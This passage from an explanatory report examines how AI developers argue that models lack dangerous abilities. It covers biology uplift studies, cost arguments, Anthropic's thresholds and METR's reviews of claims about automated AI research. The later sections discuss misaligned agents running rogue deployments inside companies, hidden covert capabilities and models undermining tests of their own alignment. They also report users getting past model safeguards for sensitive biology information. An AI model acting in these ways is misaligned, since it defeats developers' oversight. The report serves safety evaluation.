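Developers have tried to allow for this by adding margins and repeating their tests. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months in 2024 and later replaced the policy. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Naver's promise, described earlier, uses the same two figures.

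Some of the enhancements to finished models that Davidson and colleagues measured could each use up a sixfold margin. A testing schedule based on training compute also misses other changes, such as a fall in prices or the release of a rival's open-weight model. Testing every three months is sensible if prices halve that often, but at the faster of AISI's two rates they would fall by about 90% between tests.

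Cryptographers leave a much larger safety margin. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit RSA key, the current standard, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. The price of factoring would have to halve 35 times to close that gap. Even so, the US standards agency, NIST, plans to discourage these keys from 2030 and disallow them from 2035, mainly because of quantum computers. Researchers also attack smaller keys, and Nadia Heninger, who was on the team behind the 2020 record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update the recommended key sizes.

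AI developers can copy only part of what cryptographers do. Cryptographers know approximately how the work of breaking a key grows with its length, and can make that work billions of times greater by choosing a longer key. Developers have no such formula for a dangerous task and cannot make it harder for attackers in this way. They can still attempt easier versions of the task and record the cost each time. If the cost per success keeps falling on a series of harmless tasks of increasing difficulty, developers have warning before the dangerous task becomes affordable.

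### What cost does prevent

Supporters of cost arguments can reply that high costs stop most actors most of the time. A criminal who hopes to make $50,000 will not knowingly spend $100,000 on an attack. The forgery of 1024-bit signatures took five months and worked only on a rare kind of signature, so for nearly everyone it is not worth the effort. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, described an attack on this bare form of RSA as within reach of states but not very practical yet. And 2048-bit keys still protect a great deal of information, although enough work would break them.

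This reply is convincing when the harm comes from many ordinary criminals, as with fraud, because a higher price that deters 99% of them prevents most of the damage. It is much weaker when one success could kill a thousand people, because then the developer has to worry about the actor with the most money or the least concern for what the attack costs. The reply also depends on the actor's motives. Expected profit limits what a thief will spend, but it was no guide to how much Aum would spend.

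A developer can still use cost in a safety case if it makes a claim that somebody could prove wrong. The claim needs to specify:

- the actor's money, time, skills and existing computers
- the result that counts as a success, and who would be able to recognise it
- the cost per success, including failed attempts, with labour and equipment listed apart from computing
- the model, scaffold, tools and token limit behind that figure, and whether scores were still rising at the limit
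- the failures, exposure and personal losses that the actor is assumed to refuse, with evidence for each assumption
- the date of the prices, the rate at which the developer expects them to fall, and the date or event that ends the claim.

For example, a developer might claim in December 2026 that one success at a stated task costs at least $1 million with its model, so a group with $100,000 will be unable to afford it before June 2027. The cost would have to fall tenfold, or halve about 3.3 times, to come within the group's budget. The claim therefore holds until June only if the cost halves no faster than about every two months. One of AISI's two comparisons shows a slower fall and the other a faster one, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask for an earlier date.

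## Whether people can turn AI help into real-world results

A developer can concede that a model is capable and cheap to use, and still argue that the people using it could not cause serious harm. The model gives them only information, and they also need practical skill, materials, equipment and often a group that works well together. The developer claims they lack at least one of these. This argument is mostly about people, so tests of the model alone cannot settle it. Researchers have studied it most closely in biology, where many experts think laboratory skill is hard to learn from text.

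### Tacit knowledge

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people learn through practice or by working beside someone experienced. Similarly, a beginner can read in a recipe to knead dough until it feels right, but does not yet know how the dough should feel.

Two scholars of weapons programmes made the best-known case that this knowledge is a barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares state and terrorist programmes and concludes that materials and published science mattered less than whether experienced people stayed together and taught each other. Even the Soviet Union had trouble repeating one site's work at another unless experienced staff moved with it. For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel interviewed scientists who had made a virus in the laboratory and found that they had relied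 on skills their published paper did not convey. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons fits this explanation, since the group had trained scientists but too little hands-on experience.

If they are right, a model trained on text may have the same gaps as the text. But their evidence predates capable AI, which, unlike a textbook, can answer questions and analyze a photograph of a failed attempt. People can also acquire tacit knowledge through repeated failure, so the barrier only delays an actor who is patient enough.

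Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They used this case and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses to list what makes a technical project succeed, and argued that language models can put these factors into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory procedure that could apply to dangerous viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

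The Norwegian case disproves any claim that nobody can do difficult technical work from written sources. It is weaker evidence about how often people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who did, and making an explosive takes different skills from working with living cells. Accurate instructions are evidence about the model, but the dispute is over what a person could do with them. One of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it even if Brent and McKelvey are right.

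### Written tests

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* (2026) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that even studying or publishing on AI help with weapons development could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties. All the public measurements therefore use proxy tasks, and written tests are the easiest to run.

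The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model of the time did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. By July 2026, models had surpassed experts with PhDs on some tests of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, according to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

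The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. Developers also run the test in different forms. The full test has 279 questions, but the score reported for the AI model Beam covers only the 107 that don't need images.

The format also makes a low score hard to interpret. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out every true one. If its errors were independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-statement question completely right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Someone who asked it about one point at a time would find it much more useful than that score suggests.

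### Studies of novices solving problems on paper

A more realistic test gives people a problem and compares those with AI to those without it. This measures uplift directly, but participants still produce only an answer or a plan.

Early studies of this kind were reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. It also noted that causing harm takes more than information.

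That conclusion soon became harder to defend for newer models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons when it ran longer trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. When it released Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. It called this a precaution, and it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

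Zhang and colleagues ran a larger and longer study with eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those working with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025.

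Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This overall figure is not the typical gain, because the largest gain on any single test was about fourfold. Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and novices with AI did better than them on three. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

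The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. Some novices also had experience testing language models, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. But Zhang and colleagues probably reduced the measured benefit of AI help by giving everyone the key scientific paper in the longest virology task, which saved the internet group from having to find it.

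The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices evidently failed to ask for, recognise or use some of what the models could offer. Testing the models alone would therefore have overstated what these novices could achieve, but a more skilful user could get more from the same models than the novices did in the test.

### A laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience and is the largest public one of its kind. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or were short. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represented making a virus in a laboratory. Half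 had only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The graders did not know which group had produced the results.

The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. Almost nobody did, and AI made no detectable difference:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
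|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI had no effect. The P-value in the last row is below the usual 5% threshold, but this is one of several comparisons and it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it is only moderate evidence that AI helped with growing cells. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

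Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. They combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a slight hindrance as well as a large benefit. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the estimate deserves less confidence than a preregistered result would.

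Participants' reports help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show things that text cannot. On one of the harder tasks, the AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but chose the right materials about as often, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group became less confident in the models' usefulness, while the internet group became more confident.

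### What the null result can and cannot rule out

The trial is good evidence that AI did not help participants as much as expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. If AI had helped that much, the results would probably have been very different.

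So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

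A null result for uplift also doesn't show that people are unable to do the task, because uplift compares two groups, whereas an inability argument depends on how many people succeed at all. Four novices with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five without it (about one in 15 of that group). If 20 novices with AI try independently and each has a 5.2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.948²⁰). A developer could cite the trial to argue that mid-2025 models added little, but not to argue that novices cannot do this kind of work.

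Experts also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Other tasks were much harder than predicted. Experts who misjudge which steps are hard may choose the wrong proxy tasks.

Several features of the trial limit how far the result applies to a real attacker:

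- **The models' date.** The trial ended in August 2025. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, and participants had none of the models released since.
- **Time.** The 39 sessions of four hours add up to 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, and participants could not study the tasks at home. The AI group was further along at most steps, so some of its members might have finished with more time.
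- **Motivation.** Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. That is a reason to attend, but Aum's members spent years on their programmes.
- **Skill with AI.** Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so simply using AI more is probably not enough.
- **Materials and organisation.** The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its stock. They also simplified some tasks and separated them, so nobody had to obtain supplies or carry a whole project through.

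Most of these features could mean that a determined attacker would be more capable than the volunteers, but the last could make the volunteers look more capable than a real novice with no laboratory. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why scores mislead in both directions

A model's high score on a written test can overstate how much it would help a novice, because experts write the questions. They know the technical terms, include the relevant facts and leave out the rest. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models have helped trained researchers more than they helped the volunteers.

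A low score can understate how much a model can help, for reasons that have little to do with biology. In one task that Zhang and colleagues gave to models alone, a refusal scored zero. A model can also score lower because it has a smaller budget than the people it is compared with. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a biological design task in which human participants had two to three hours and the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. It estimates that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

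A developer cannot correct for either error by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap between performance on the test and in the laboratory depends on the user's skill. Developers therefore need separate evidence for novices and experts, which is one reason to set separate thresholds for them.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1, and another for help with novel ones, CB-2. They differ in the actor, the help and the harm:

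| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Help that counts | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Replacing a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
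| Anthropic's view of Claude Mythos 5 | Treats the model as having this ability | Judges that the model falls short |

For known weapons, Anthropic no longer relies on its models being unable to help. It relies on filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so a filter failure now matters more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026.

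Anthropic still makes an inability argument about novel weapons, though with less confidence than before. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 months later, it reached the same formal conclusion but called it "a much less clear judgment" and said that without safeguards the model could give such actors significant uplift.

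The August report bases that conclusion largely on the models' weak strategic judgement. A team developing something new has to decide which ideas to pursue and when to abandon one, and Anthropic's experts found the models poor at this. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, citing weak strategic judgement, weak expert-level ideas and poorly calibrated confidence in technical advice. These are plausible limits on replacing a leading scientist, but they are less relevant to a team that already has good judgement and lacks one piece of technical knowledge.

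In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) objects that a single exchange with a model could be enough for a group held up by a single problem. He also questions how the company calculates the risk. By his account, the August report puts the chance that a given actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon within a decade at 5–20%. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The report's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, matches the result for about ten actors. Of these figures, AI help would change the chance of success, so a model that tripled it would triple the total.

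### The change to the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic changed the second threshold on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that the old version applied to models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons, and the new one applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

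The new wording has some merit. Almost any capable model saves a skilled team some time, so a threshold of significant help may not distinguish a convenient model from a dangerous one. If a shortage of specialists is what prevents these weapons, a model that could replace the specialists would remove that barrier. The new wording is also stricter in one respect. In February, Anthropic had described the threat as damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new threshold starts at damage comparable to it.

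But the change makes it easier to claim inability. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, that it can significantly uplift well-resourced actors, sounds much like the old threshold. thezvi accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will look at nothing else. A model could, for instance, make a hundred moderately skilled people somewhat more productive without replacing any leading specialist. He also argues that companies should rarely loosen a threshold when a model is approaching it, because they make commitments in advance to resist the reasons that occur to people at that moment. He credits Anthropic with taking the danger seriously in practice, since it put very strict filters on biology questions anyway.

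The new threshold is also harder to test. Anthropic wants to compare its models with specialists who, by its definition, number only in the hundreds worldwide, and few of them will be available to grade an AI. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but notes that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Even if all three judged the help inadequate, up to 63% of similar experts could disagree, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3), the calculation behind the rule of three). The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside body to check this part of its assessment before release, although it had done so for other risks. They recommend more experts, new automated tests and an independent assessor with access to the unpublished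 evidence.

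## How developers' 2026 risk reports argue inability

In 2026, Anthropic discounted the dangers of novel weapons and automated AI research on the grounds that its models lacked the necessary abilities. METR examined the claim about AI research several times between spring and November, so its reviews show what happened to one inability argument as the models improved.

Anthropic worried about how fast progress might become if a model took over AI research, although this would not injure anyone directly. One country could gain a lasting lead, and other dangers from AI could arrive sooner. A model with dangerous goals could also exploit the technology it had helped invent. Anthropic had no agreed estimate of how likely this was, but it thought the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat in its report.

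### A survey of sixteen staff

The Risk Report of February 2026 dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic reasoned that the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was far from being able to take over all of the company's research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the model could not automate research in robotics, energy or cyberwarfare either. It therefore rated the risk of a catastrophe as "very low". The case depended entirely on the missing ability, and Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence for it:

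| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, just above the "rule-out" mark of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" believed the model met the threshold |
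| Pace of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady for a year, with low confidence |

The two sets of research tasks no longer supported the claim. The model scored near the maximum on the first set. On the second, a score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored slightly above that. This does not prove that the model can do the job, since the tasks are scaled-down versions of real projects, but it leaves the developer without the evidence the test was meant to provide. Anthropic acknowledged that the ability was becoming harder to rule out with concrete tests.

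That left the survey as the main evidence. Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They thought the model could not manage itself through a vague, week-long task and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done.

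A staff survey has some advantages over a test. The respondents had used the model in real work, where tasks are longer and messier than in a benchmark, and the question allowed for better scaffolds. But they also had to forecast what other people could build around the model in three months, and they had not tried to build it themselves. Some based their opinions partly on non-final versions of the model.

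### METR's review in May

METR had access to unpublished details of the survey. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research and that the risk was very low, but it found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR's most serious criticism of the survey concerned the answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered everyone from a respondent who put the chance at one in a thousand to one who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would be alarming for an ability that Anthropic associates with the largest harms in its report. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting respondents write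 in any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a less alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey, although the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure. This kind of follow-up also corrects mistakes in only one direction, because nobody would have found out if one of the other 11 had misread the question and underestimated the model.

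One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a second conversation, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped the objection from its updated review.

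The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor problem. Its earlier controlled trials with software developers had led it to doubt more generally whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Such misjudgements could make a model look better or worse than it is, so a survey cannot correct for them without some outside measurement.

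METR also questioned the reasoning from the survey to the risk rating. Anthropic had assumed, without giving an argument, that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in each field. It also objected that a model could be dangerous without replacing every researcher. If AI ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become very fast. METR agreed with the inability claim, but because of these objections it marked itself "uncertain" about whether inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low.

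METR accepted the final conclusion mostly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in several months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this evidence.

The record of public use is useful evidence because it includes users with better scaffolds and more specialised knowledge than any test team, but it becomes available only after release. If a developer releases a model because it seems incapable, and months of uneventful use later confirm this, the developer still had weaker evidence when it made the decision. The record also comes too late to inform decisions about internal use before release, which matters here because the feared acceleration would happen inside the company.

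### Thirty-eight hard tasks in June

By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had stronger models. METR had already found it hard to measure Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range were unstable. If a model failed all five tasks and they were equally hard, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45% by the calculation behind the rule of three (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

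In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them research-related, to try to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR could not set an upper limit and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

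METR did find that Mythos 5 sometimes misinterpreted detailed instructions, and that on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Anthropic's staff had described similar failures of judgement in February. These failures could plausibly prevent a model from running a research programme, but METR observed them on a small number of tasks, and they might matter much less if a person made the important choices.

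METR concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. This claim is narrow, because it would also be true of a model that finished most of such a project but needed a researcher's help twice, or one that finished the whole project half the time. METR based its conclusion partly on how the model fit the existing trend and on a little information from Anthropic, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

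In September, METR (2026) relied even more on the developer when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background information about earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

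This change makes sense because a company's internal records can cover months of real research, which no outsider can reproduce in ten days. But the reviewer then depends on the developer for the data as well as the model, and can no longer offer the kind of independent evidence that persuaded METR in May. The difficulty remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

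### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic changed the threshold itself before its next Risk Report. Under the version of its policy in force from 8 July 2026, a company-wide acceleration could meet the threshold as well as a single very capable model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two routes:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
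- Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

The route through acceleration covers the gap that METR had identified, since research can become much faster while people remain in charge of it. It also changes what Anthropic has to prove. Outsiders can test, to some extent, whether a model is able to replace a researcher, but "AI has not doubled our pace" is a claim about the company. Checking it requires a baseline, confidential data and a way to separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring more people and buying more computing power.

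In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the doubling, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. METR, which read the private version of the Risk Report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible.

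METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5% below 2. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. Anthropic could truthfully write "less than 2", but a reader would probably have imagined a larger margin. As in February, Anthropic turned an uncertain quantity into a yes-or-no answer and published the answer. February's "none of the participants" could have been true even if every participant had thought the chance was 40%.

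In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

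On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

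Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the threshold looked already crossed, and estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress depends on both the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only one of the inputs to better methods. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the improvement in efficiency grows with the square root of labour:

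required speed-up of labour ≈ (2 to 3)² ≈ 4 to 9 times

Cotra raised this to about ten times because discoveries become harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Anthropic staff had informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but METR's doubts about such self-reports apply here too. The calculation also assumes that labour and experiments are equally important. Even so, it explains how a company could double its pace while its models, despite doing the great majority of the work, remained unable to replace its researchers.

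Outsiders had little chance of checking any of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other companies speed up, which is a reasonable concern because publishing it might increase the danger being assessed. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that progress across the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The case for acceleration became stronger when analysts added unreleased Anthropic models.

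Anthropic's own position changed within days. At the beginning of November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, according to Zinner, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This conclusion did not require a released model to pass a particular test.

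Developers have good reason to act on expectations, because a finding of inability based on observed results may already be out of date when they publish it. Benchmark scores measure finished models, and the research behind those models took place months earlier. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened. But Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders could not assess the forecast.

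### Means, motive and opportunity

Misalignment is the danger that an AI agent causes harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. It differs from the danger of a model speeding up research, since that model may be doing exactly what its developer wants. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of misalignment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined rogue deployments, in which agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

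According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means covers the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covers why they might try, and opportunity covers whether conditions inside the company would allow an attempt to succeed. An agent needs all three to cause harm on purpose, so a convincing argument that any one of them is missing would be enough to rule out deliberate harm.

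An inability argument claims that a model lacks the means to cause harm. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, a claim that it lacks the motive is a trustworthiness argument, and a claim that it lacks the opportunity is a control argument. This division helps a reviewer see which kind of evidence supports a conclusion. A long record of good behaviour is evidence about motive, not inability, even if both appear in the same report. Means and opportunity can overlap, as they did when models had internet access by mistake during tests.

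Anthropic's Risk Reports combine all three kinds of argument. In February, two of its four main claims about sabotage by Opus 4.6 were about inability. Anthropic argued that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, and that it had limited ability to work on long tasks or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In August, Anthropic made eight claims about misalignment, and only the first, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, was plainly about inability. Most of the others were about whether the models had bad goals and whether the company could limit the harm if they did. Anthropic also listed as a limitation of its case that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

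In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

Anthropic had built most of its case on other claims, but the reviewers relied most on the inability claim, so their conclusion depends on the pace of progress. If a developer expects its models to take 12 months to acquire a dangerous ability, and progress then doubles in speed, they will take about six months. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is therefore a reason to repeat the October review sooner than planned.

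### Applying safeguards without proof of danger

When a developer cannot determine whether a model has an ability, it can treat the model as if it does. Anthropic made this kind of precautionary classification when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3.

Claude Opus 4 fell narrowly short of Anthropic's threshold in one of the tests behind that decision. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the results. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 group's score was about 2.5 times the internet group's, and Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times.

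| Model | Score | Ratio to internet group | Ratio if the score is at either end of its margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Opus 4 was below the threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. But its margin of error included the threshold, and Sonnet 4's did not. The ranges in the last column ignore uncertainty in the internet group's score, which would widen both. Anthropic also considered other evidence, and decided it could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. Opus 4 would have passed if Anthropic had compared only the central estimate with the threshold.

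OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product met its High threshold in biology, but treated it as High and applied the safeguards for that level. The two companies use different thresholds and tests, but both assumed the higher risk level when they were uncertain, as the presumption behind a safety case requires.

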